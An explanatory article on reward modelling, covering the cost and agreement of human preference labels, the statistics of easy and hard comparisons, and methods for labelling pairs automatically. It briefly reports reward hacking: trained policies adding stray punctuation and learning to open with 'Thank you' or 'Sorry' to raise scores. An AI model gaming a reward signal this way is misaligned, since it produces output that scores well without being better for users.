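# Automatically labelled preference comparisons in reward modelling

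## Reward models, preference comparisons and the cost of human labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text by how good people would find it. Chatbot developers use reward models to train for qualities that no formula defines, such as helpfulness, clarity or humour. The model learns to score from preference comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The labels originally came from paid annotators, who are slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have machines supply some of the labels, especially where the better response is obvious.

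### From a comparison to a score

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" Response A recommends six minutes and then cold water. Response B recommends fifteen minutes, in a longer and friendlier paragraph. An annotator picks A, which makes A the "chosen" response and B the "rejected" one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one comparison, or pair. The label is relative, so the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the alternative (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Annotators often also record how much better it is. For NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues offered six grades, ranging from A being much better to B being much better. Developers commonly reduce such grades to a plain choice before training.

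Engineers usually build the reward model out of an existing language model, adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. Something has to connect these scores to the annotator's choice, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the item's score, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A, gives

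P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair, that amounts to minimising

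loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the untrained model scores the egg answers at 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B, perhaps because B is longer. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice, A, a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. The gradient pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a strength equal to one minus that probability, here 0.69. If one training step moves the scores to 0.5 and 1.1, the probability rises to 35% and the loss falls to 1.04. Once A leads by 3, the strength is only 0.05 and the pair hardly changes the model, which limits how much the model can learn from easy pairs. The weights are shared across all texts, so each step also shifts the scores of answers that no annotator has seen. Most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

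### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the model in training, known as the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), Google researchers who compared human with machine labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained their policies to maximise the average of

(1 − β) × reward − β × divergence

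The divergence term measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that optimises it hard enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Even with the penalty, their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking, and they removed these before people judged the results.

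Best-of-N selection samples N responses to the same prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Rejection sampling makes the same selection and then fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. DPO needs the same labelled pairs as reward model training.

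One batch of labels is also not enough. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Teams therefore prefer comparisons between responses from their current models (on-policy data), and they buy more as training continues. According to Lambert, Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

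### Price, time and agreement

In an often-used early estimate, Lee and colleagues put the cost of a human label at $0.67 and a machine label at $0.06, both based on 2023 list prices. They assumed that a human annotator reads 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words, and that a machine label takes two queries to GPT-4, with the order of the responses reversed in the second. They left out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts.

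The gap has since widened. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for AI feedback. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of what a fixed budget buys, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including the cost of generating the conversation. They based the human figure on older data, dividing a crowdworker bill of at least $60,000, reported in 2022, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it paid for. At the company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report only $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models, but some of their annotators were unpaid co-authors. For ordinary chat data, it is reasonable to estimate that a human label costs about a hundred times as much as a machine label, though the true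 human cost could be several times higher or lower. Careful projects also pay for more than one label per pair. Wang and colleagues, for example, collected three to five independent labels for each.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. Skywork's annotators, fewer than 20 people, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months. That comes to about 100,000 labels, while the reward models were trained on 26 million pairs. Teams that buy labels from a vendor also have to wait. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, the earliest of which are the most likely to be discarded. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead.

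Expert judgement costs far more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise judgements and 1,539 scores against a rubric in about 242 hours. At $1,000 an hour for law-firm lawyers and $125 for the rest, their time was worth $48,500, or roughly $16 per evaluation. The physicians who judged medical answers for *ProMedical* (2026) received $4 for each pair, which took about half an hour, including detailed checks against criteria. That payment is a poor guide to the market price, since half an hour at the lower of the two lawyers' rates would cost $62.50. The comparisons in *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals compare finished work from their own occupation, took the longest. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report an average of more than an hour for each.

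People frequently disagree on the labels this money buys. Two annotators in the study by Banerjee and colleagues picked the same response in 80% of helpfulness comparisons and 60% of summarization comparisons, where chance would give 50%. They judged only 50 pairs per task, so either figure could be off by more than ten points. The professionals in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. Annotators also sometimes change their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68%. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

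Some datasets look much more consistent. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89 out of 1. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differed widely. It therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and is little help in estimating how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

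### Three ways for a comparison to be hard

Annotators disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some pairs are hard because the responses are close in quality. For example, one summary of a post may cover slightly more of what matters than another, so a reader leans towards it but wavers. If someone picks a given side with probability p on each occasion, the chance of two matching choices is p² + (1 − p)², and the 58.6% for "slightly better" pairs corresponds to a p of about 0.7. Extra labels help here. If nine independent annotators each favour the better summary with probability 0.7, the majority favours it 90% of the time. This benefit shrinks towards zero as the responses approach equal quality. Liu and colleagues found pairs in which both responses merely asked the user to clarify a vague question, in different words, and no number of votes would reveal much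 about which was better.

Other pairs are difficult to check. Lay readers may well prefer a fluent but wrong answer about the dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease to a correct one in plainer prose. If each reader chooses the wrong answer with probability 0.6, a majority of nine will choose it 73% of the time, so buying more lay labels makes the result worse. A physician with half an hour can find the mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Good tools can partly substitute for expertise. When annotators at Skywork worked without AI assistance, they matched the project's carefully verified labels on only 81% of pairs with a fairly objective answer. Expertise also has limits, as the 71% in GDPval suggests. Its graders weighed accuracy but also style and layout, about which professionals differ.

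In contested pairs, people want different things. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets, and the other rhymed more loosely and joked about the fish's three-second memory. Asking a thousand more readers would show what share of readers prefers the couplets, and asking a panel of poets would show what poets like. Neither would establish which poem a model should write for a given user, because that depends on whose taste should count.

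The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent the difference between annotators who disagree and annotators who are unsure. If 70% of annotators firmly prefer the couplets and 30% firmly prefer the joke, the loss is lowest when the couplets' reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same if every annotator is unsure and picks the couplets 70% of the time. In early experiments that they describe as under-studied, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. A common response is to drop pairs with high disagreement. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for doing so: the task may have been too subjective, or the annotators may have missed something important. In the second case, dropping the pair discards a comparison that an expert could have labelled correctly.

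### Dividing the work

An easy comparison, by contrast, has a quality gap so large that careful judges nearly always agree on which response is better, so paying a person to label it seems wasteful. The proposal is to give such pairs automatic labels, meaning labels assigned without a person judging that pair, and to have people judge the hard ones. Lambert describes later research on AI feedback as pointing this way, with people labelling a set of challenging examples and machines labelling most of the data. The scheme needs accurate automatic labels for easy pairs and a way to identify those pairs before anyone has judged them.

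How much machine labelling saves depends heavily on what makes the remaining pairs hard. Suppose a machine can label 80,000 of 100,000 pairs at a cent each. If every human label costs $1.30, the total cost falls from $130,000 to $26,800, a saving of 79%. But if the other 20,000 pairs need a lawyer at $16 each, and the easy ones would still cost $1.30 each by hand, the total falls from $424,000 to $320,800, a saving of only 24%.

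## How much a reward model learns from easy and hard comparisons

Having machines label the easy pairs saves money only if the reward model learns something from them. Early in training, the model may need labels that are obvious to a person, such as that a clear answer beats a string of random words, but each further label of this kind adds less. Fisher information, a standard tool in statistics, measures how much each label adds.

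### The information in a single label

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is d, the gap between the true scores of the two responses. Suppose the label follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no careless mistakes on top, so that the better response wins with probability p = σ(d). Write y = 1 if it wins and y = 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label is

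y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to d is y − p. This slope is zero on average, and the Fisher information is its variance:

I(d) = p(1 − p)

The information per label is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. The variance of the best possible estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information, so estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 labels if the responses are equally good, 20 if the gap is 1 and about 600 if it is 5. Large gaps take more labels because the better response's win rate barely changes as the gap grows, from 99.3% at a gap of 5 to 99.8% at a gap of 6.

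Close pairs lose much of this advantage if annotators skim. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, uses a factor β for how strongly an annotator's choices respond to the gap. The information from a comparison is then β²p(1 − p), so halving β cuts the information from a near-tied pair to a quarter.

### Why the closest pairs are not always best

A reward model does not estimate each gap separately. It learns weights that apply to every text. In the simplest case there is one feature, say the number of correct facts in a response, and one weight w, the reward for each fact. If the two responses differ by x facts, the gap is d = wx, and the information about the weight is

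I(w) = x² p(1 − p)

Widening the gap now has two effects. It makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers p(1 − p), but it also increases x². With w set to 1, the figures are:

| Gap | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
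| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

A comparison gives the most information about the weight w when the gap d between the two responses is about 2.4, where d × tanh(d/2) = 2. Such a pair is fairly easy, with the better response winning 92% of the time. Even a gap of 5 is nearly three times as informative as a gap of 0.5. If both responses contain the same number of facts, each is equally likely to win whatever a fact is worth, so the label carries no information about w.

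*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats the reward model's internal state just before the final layer as a list of features and computes the information about all the final weights at once. Each pair contributes a matrix, the outer product of its feature differences with themselves, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response is preferred. A pair is therefore informative when its responses differ a lot in their features but the outcome is still uncertain. The paper compares a trivial pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is.

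When quality depends on several features, two responses can be very different and still almost equally good. If one is more accurate and the other much clearer, the label shows how annotators trade accuracy against clarity. Two differently worded requests for clarification, like those Liu and colleagues found, are also nearly tied, but they differ in almost nothing that matters. A small gap in quality is therefore not enough to distinguish these two kinds of pairs.

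### When easy pairs repeat the same lesson

Suppose the labelling budget is $1,300, automatic labels cost $0.01 each, and human labels cost $1.30 each. The reward depends on two features, relevance and accuracy, each with a true weight of 1. Easy pairs differ only in relevance, by 5, and hard pairs differ only in accuracy, by 1. The hard pairs need human labels.

Spending the whole budget on automatic labels buys 130,000 of them, which give a standard error of 0.007 for the relevance weight but provide no information about the accuracy weight. If the developer instead spends $100 on 10,000 automatic labels and the remaining $1,200 on 923 human labels, the standard error for relevance rises to 0.025, which is still small, and the accuracy weight can be estimated with a standard error of 0.074. The first $100 of automatic labels is therefore very good value, but spending another $1,200 on them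 would add almost nothing useful because the relevance weight is already known precisely.

The result would be very different if the easy pairs also varied in accuracy. At these prices, one human label costs as much as 130 automatic ones. If few of the automatic labels are wrong, those 130 together carry about 110 times as much information about a shared weight as the single human label. The value of easy pairs therefore depends on whether they cover the same distinctions as the hard ones.

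Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that how efficiently a model learns from a dataset depends on two properties. The first is the margin, which is the size of the gaps between compared responses. Wider margins make learning more efficient. The second is connectivity, which is how well the comparisons link different responses to one another. If every good answer is compared only with gibberish, the data contain no direct comparison between two good answers.

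They also work out what a reward model learns when all chosen responses come from a good source and all rejected ones come, independently, from a bad source. The ideal score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. A model that learns this score is excellent at detecting text from the good source, but this helps it rank two responses from that source only to the extent that their quality varies with the same features that distinguish the two sources.

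The distinctions a developer most needs a reward model to learn may be finer than those in easy comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the chosen response is the best of several samples. Drawing more samples widens all the gaps between the compared responses and makes the reward easier to learn. But the paper notes that in reasoning tasks, the crucial distinction is between a correct solution and a plausible near-miss. Thousands of comparisons between correct solutions and nonsense may do little to teach a model that distinction.

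Shen and colleagues tested a selection rule that guards against repetition. The rule, which statisticians call D-optimal design, picks the batch of pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant. In the budget example, the determinant is the product of the information about the two weights, so a dataset with no information about one weight scores zero, however precisely it determines the other. The 130,000 easy pairs therefore score zero, and the mixed purchase scores about 300,000.

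Researchers compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, using responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. After each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels, they retrained a small reward model and used it to rank responses to new prompts and to pick the best of 500. D-optimal selection and a variant that takes account of earlier labels did best, ahead of both the rule that picks the most uncertain pairs and the rule that picks the largest predicted gaps. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, so the experiment does not show how well the rules work when annotators are tired or careless.

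### Filtering pairs for reward models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides the oldest evidence on dropping hard pairs. Annotators compared summaries and recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. For each annotator, the team estimated the confidence level above which labels would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model's accuracy less than those above it, but leaving out the low-confidence labels made the model worse. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help. The paper gives no figures for these effects, but their direction fits the theory, in which a low-confidence label still carries information.

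Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the opposite recommendation in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue dataset, and used it to measure the gap in each pair. They kept only the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a new reward model on those and used it to train a policy. GPT-4 judged how often the policy's answers beat the chosen responses in the dataset.

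| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, measured on 512 prompts, so they probably overstate the gain somewhat. Still, the improvement over using all pairs is 5 to 11 points, which is too large to be due to chance alone.

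The likely reason is noise in the labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a sample of pairs twelve times each. Its choices matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time for the fifth with the smallest. Many of the pairs the filter removed therefore had labels that were close to random, or wrong. Reward models trained only on the small-gap pairs scored below 50% on test comparisons.

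Lin and colleagues' findings conflict with those of Stiennon and colleagues less than they seem to. Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy, and Lin and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models were about equally accurate. The filtered models were more confident, and the benefit appeared only when a policy was trained against them. Performance fell when Lin and colleagues filtered too strictly, which they attribute to the model learning too simple a preference.

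In a more controlled experiment, reward models also learned more from wide gaps. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ranked ten responses to each prompt with an existing reward model. They built one dataset from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and the worst, and simulated annotators who err more often on close pairs. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to select better responses than the base model already produced, while those trained on the extreme pairs did much better. Random pairs had gaps almost as small as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary sampling from one model produces many comparisons of little value.

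### Comparing answers to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts to widen the gap in quality between them. In their model, the quality of responses varies around an average for each prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that average, so they differ only in their variation around it. Responses to different prompts can also differ in their averages, so the expected gap is at least as large. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap is large.

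If the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they will label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. If average reward varies as much between prompts as reward varies among responses to a single prompt, pairing responses across prompts doubles the variance of the gap and raises the share to about 72.5%.

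Sun and colleagues tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, using six language models, two datasets and 40,000 simulated labels per run. Reward models trained on these comparisons picked better responses from 500 candidates than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The gain was largest where the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and pairing across prompts did no obvious harm where quality already varied. Shen and colleagues, the same three researchers, later found that pairing across prompts also improved all eight of their selection rules.

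These results call for caution for two reasons. Part of the wider gap comes from differences between prompts, and learning which prompts are easy does not help a reward model rank answers to the same prompt. The simulated annotators also had an advantage over people, because a reward model scores every response on one scale. A person would have to decide whether a good recipe for boiled eggs is better than a mediocre explanation of tax law, and the experiments do not show that people can do this consistently.

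The same paper also gives a theoretical reason not to widen the gap too far. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the learned score difference that grows in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a tied pair and about 150 at a gap of 5. They therefore advise comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, which makes it easier to learn how far apart two scores should be, although the labels are less reliable.

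### Selecting pairs for DPO

Most other experiments on the quality gap use DPO, in which the implicit reward for a response is how much training has raised its probability relative to the starting model. DPO's loss has the same form as a reward model's, but each update changes the policy itself, so the results may not carry over to reward models.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score responses from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on equally large sets of pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, or by at least 4. The middle set gave the best average over the benchmarks, 1.29 points above the small differences and 5.42 above the large ones. This resembles the theoretical peak at 2.4 only by coincidence, because points on a judge's scale are not Bradley-Terry scores. A difference of at least 4 means that the rejected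 response scored 5 or less, so the large-gap set contained many poor responses. In a separate test with similar score differences, training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Some of the apparent harm from large gaps may therefore come from weak responses.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), Yang, Cui and colleagues selected pairs before a fixed reward model labelled them. They generated eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions with their policy, then used its implicit rewards to predict the gap for every possible pair. Training on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest worked worst. But the policy's ranking matched the labels in only 63% of the pairs with the largest predicted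 gap for each instruction, against 55% for the smallest, so many of the supposedly easy pairs were not easy. Because the reward model was fixed, the labels for close pairs also lacked the inconsistency that human annotators would bring.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on hard pairs can make a model worse. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and measured its loss on the other half, repeating this three times. They counted a pair as difficult if its average loss was high. Training only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-scored responses, raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. Longer answers account for part of these gains, which were 12 and 6.7 percentage points after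 correcting for length.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn. As evidence, they report that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If that trend continues, there would be less reason to drop hard pairs when training today's much larger models. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so they concluded that mislabelling was not the main problem. This test can rule out that most of those labels were wrong, but not that half were, because reversing them all would then leave just as many errors as before. Keeping only the very easiest pairs also reduced performance.

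In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend training on almost exactly the pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. They rank pairs by the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and keep the lowest tenth. The DPO loss rises as this difference falls, so these pairs have the highest loss under the ranking model. Training on the selected tenth beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases, across four datasets, including UltraFeedback, and for both reward models and DPO policies.

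Qi and colleagues explain their result by arguing that pairs with a small gap produce larger updates. That holds for the gap calculated by the model being trained, at its current stage of training, but they measure the gap with a different model that has already gone through preference training. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of a related training method, points out that at the first update of a DPO run every pair has an implicit gap of zero and so gets the same weight, however far apart its ratings are. The lowest gaps in the ranking are also negative, meaning the ranking model scores the rejected response higher. Such a pair may hold a useful correction or a wrong label. The two studies' results may conflict because Gao and colleagues trained their ranking model on the same dataset while Qi and colleagues used existing ones, but neither study settles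 this.

Very large gaps are also rare in ordinary data. When *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* raised the minimum difference in rating from one point to five, the number of usable pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. Developers who want many pairs with an unmistakable gap usually have to create them deliberately.

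## Labels that follow from how the two responses were produced

A developer can create a wide quality gap between two responses by producing them under unequal conditions. For example, a model can answer a question once with instructions to be helpful and once with instructions to be unhelpful, and the developer can label the helpful attempt as chosen without comparing the two. The developer can also choose a large model's response over a small model's, or an answer over a damaged copy of itself. Because these labels are based on how the responses were produced, they are correct only if the better conditions also produced the better response.

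### Contrasting prompts

In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used contrasting prompts to train chatbots without human labels. They started with LLaMA, a language model with no chatbot training, and about 40,000 prompts for each task. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one with a short description such as "giving a helpful response" beside the assistant's name and the other with "giving an unhelpful response". LLaMA completed both, and the researchers labelled the output of the positive prompt as the chosen response. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train a policy with 7 billion parameters.

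The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to bring out the desired quality. In other respects the two prompts should look as similar as possible, so that the responses do not also differ in unrelated ways. A few words were enough to create a contrast, so Yang and colleagues suggest that keeping the prompts similar often deserves more attention than strengthening the contrast. They also removed many mentions of politeness from their descriptions, because the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

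In one conversation, the contrasting prompts produced opposite responses to a user who wanted to make a damaging claim about someone. The positive prompt led LLaMA to call this a bad idea and warn of the consequences for the person, while the negative prompt led it to encourage the user. Two responses sampled from the ordinary prompt both helped the user, but LLaMA, acting as judge, gave one of them a 58% chance of being better.

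The main alternative in the experiments was to sample two responses from an ordinary prompt and ask a model to judge them. The same model, with either 7 or 30 billion parameters, wrote and judged the responses. The policy always had 7 billion parameters. For each test, people compared 200 pairs of outputs from the two trained policies on an eight-point scale. Each pair of scores below adds up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

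| What people judged | Contrasting prompts vs AI-judged pairs, 7B | Contrasting prompts vs AI-judged pairs, 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 vs 3.38 | 4.71 vs 4.29 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 4.64 vs 4.36 | 4.50 vs 4.50 |
| Helpfulness on ordinary requests | 5.88 vs 3.12 | 4.51 vs 4.49 |
| Quality of story outlines | 5.97 vs 3.03 | 4.76 vs 4.24 |

Contrasting prompts were clearly better than AI judging on three of the four measures when the 7B model produced the pairs, but at most slightly better when the 30B model did. GPT-4 compared 1,000 outputs per test and preferred the AI-judged version for 64% of the story outlines at 30B. Length may explain part of the advantage at 7B, where the policy trained with contrasting prompts wrote 118 tokens on average for ordinary requests and the policy trained with AI-judged pairs wrote 35. At 30B the averages were 108 and 85.

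To test how much the labels mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting pairs but had LLaMA relabel them by judging which response was better. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With the 30B model, the range was 36% to 55%. The 7B model was therefore much better at writing a good and a bad response than at telling them apart afterwards, while the 30B model could do both.

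Yang and colleagues explain the narrower advantage at 30B by the larger model's ability to label closer pairs. Their own check on label accuracy supports a version of this. They trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and counted how often it agreed with each method's labels on that method's own pairs:

| Labels | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 30B |
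|---|---|---|---|---|
| From contrasting prompts | 54% | 68% | 60% | 74% |
| From the AI judge | 44% | 56% | 46% | 66% |

The labels from contrasting prompts were still more accurate at 30B, by 8 to 14 points, although the resulting policies were almost equally good. Pairs of similar responses can teach a reward model more when the labels are correct, which may have made up for the judge's extra errors. Yang and colleagues also used the same prompts at both model sizes, and they suggest a weaker contrast for larger models so that the two responses do not become trivially easy to tell apart.

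The reward models' accuracy was less impressive than the policies' results in human evaluation. On 2,000 human comparisons, the reward models trained on contrasting prompts agreed with people on 64% to 67% of helpfulness pairs but only 52% to 56% of harmlessness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Apparently, a reward model can improve a policy even if it can't rank responses that people find hard to tell apart.

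The AI judge was also a weak baseline by later standards. When the researchers added worked examples to the judge's prompt at 30B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the judge's labels for harmlessness in 58% of comparisons, although that policy had become less helpful and often gave the same evasive reply. The experiments show that contrasting prompts are useful when no good judge is available, but they provide little evidence on whether the method would beat a current language model acting as judge.

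The advantage also shrank when Yang and colleagues repeated the 7B experiment with human-labelled pairs making up 20% of each dataset. On ordinary requests, GPT-4 then preferred the policy trained with contrasting prompts in 56% of comparisons, down from 85% without the human-labelled pairs. A project that already pays people to label some of its data may therefore gain much less from better automatic labels than the results without human labels suggest.

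### Damaging a response on purpose

Robotics researchers had already obtained rankings by deliberately making behaviour worse. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained a policy to copy demonstrations of a task, then made it take random actions some of the time. Their method, D-REX, ranks each run by its share of random actions, so a run with 20% ranks above one with 60%. They trained a reward function on these rankings and then a new policy on that reward function. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, the new policy could do considerably better than the demonstrator.

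The D-REX label reflects how much noise the researchers added. It works as a measure of quality as long as the copied policy is good enough for random actions to make it worse. If the copy is little better than random, the ranking means almost nothing. Noise is convenient because a developer can increase it in small steps to control how far apart the two responses are.

Random noise is less useful for text, because replacing words at random soon produces gibberish, from which a reward model learns little. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make responses worse in more realistic ways. The model first writes one response as usual. The method then sets the label by choosing whether the second response should be better or worse than the first. A second prompt gives the model its first response and a list of qualities, such as coherence, accuracy and coverage. The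 model picks a few of these and writes a new response that is better or worse in those respects. If the new response is meant to be better, the original becomes the rejected response.

In their example, a Reddit user describes how a police officer made the user's parents accept an expensive tow truck while they were waiting for AAA, the American motoring association. The good summary mentions the call to AAA. The damaged version is just as fluent but leaves it out, so the reader doesn't learn that the parents had already arranged help. This kind of omission is more like the mistakes in real summaries than scrambled words are.

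Shen and colleagues generated their data with Google's PaLM 2 and trained four small reward models on three datasets. These results are for the smallest version of Gemini Nano, as the share of test pairs on which the reward model agreed with the dataset's label:

| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% |
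| Original and AI-judged pairs | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Original and RLCD pairs | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Original and RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

The other three reward models followed much the same pattern. In all twelve combinations of reward model and dataset, training on RMBoost pairs alone gave lower accuracy than training on the original pairs, by 2 to 18 points. Adding RMBoost pairs to the original pairs always raised accuracy, by 1 to 11 points, while adding AI-judged pairs always lowered it. This is good evidence for using constructed pairs to supplement existing labels, but not to replace them. Because UltraFeedback's own labels come from machine scores, its column does not measure agreement with people.

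The proportion of constructed pairs also matters. Constructed pairs made up 30% to 50% of the mixed datasets. When Shen and colleagues used seven constructed pairs for every original one in a pilot on the question-answering data, performance fell. The constructed pairs may have made it harder for the reward model to learn distinctions found only in the original pairs, as the calculation with relevance and accuracy in the previous section suggests, but the pilot did not test this explanation.

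Accuracy in the mixed setting fell by 1.6 to 4.3 points when the instructions asked generally for a good or bad response instead of naming specific qualities. Shen and colleagues also tried taking good answers already in the datasets and making them worse. This did better than the standard method on two of the three datasets and removed the need to generate the first response.

A language model then checked the finished pairs, and the researchers discarded those where it disagreed with the intended label, which were about 25% of RMBoost pairs but fewer than 5% of RLCD pairs. Shen and colleagues think the rates differ because RLCD changes only one quality at a time. The 25% is not the share of RMBoost pairs that were mislabelled, because the checker also makes mistakes, and its labels reduced accuracy in the main experiment. Skipping the check made results at most 1.2 points worse.

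### Larger models over smaller ones

It is even simpler to compare the output of a strong model with that of a weak one. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, built a chatbot called ALMoST in this way. They assumed that larger models write better responses, and that more and better example conversations in the prompt also help. Five versions of LLaMA answered each of 10,000 questions, and the researchers ranked the answers in this fixed order:

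| Rank | Model size | Example conversations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30B | 3, written by the researchers to be fuller and more faithful |
| 2 | 30B | 5 standard ones |
| 3 | 13B | 3 standard ones |
| 4 | 7B | 3 standard ones |
| 5 | 7B | 1 standard one |

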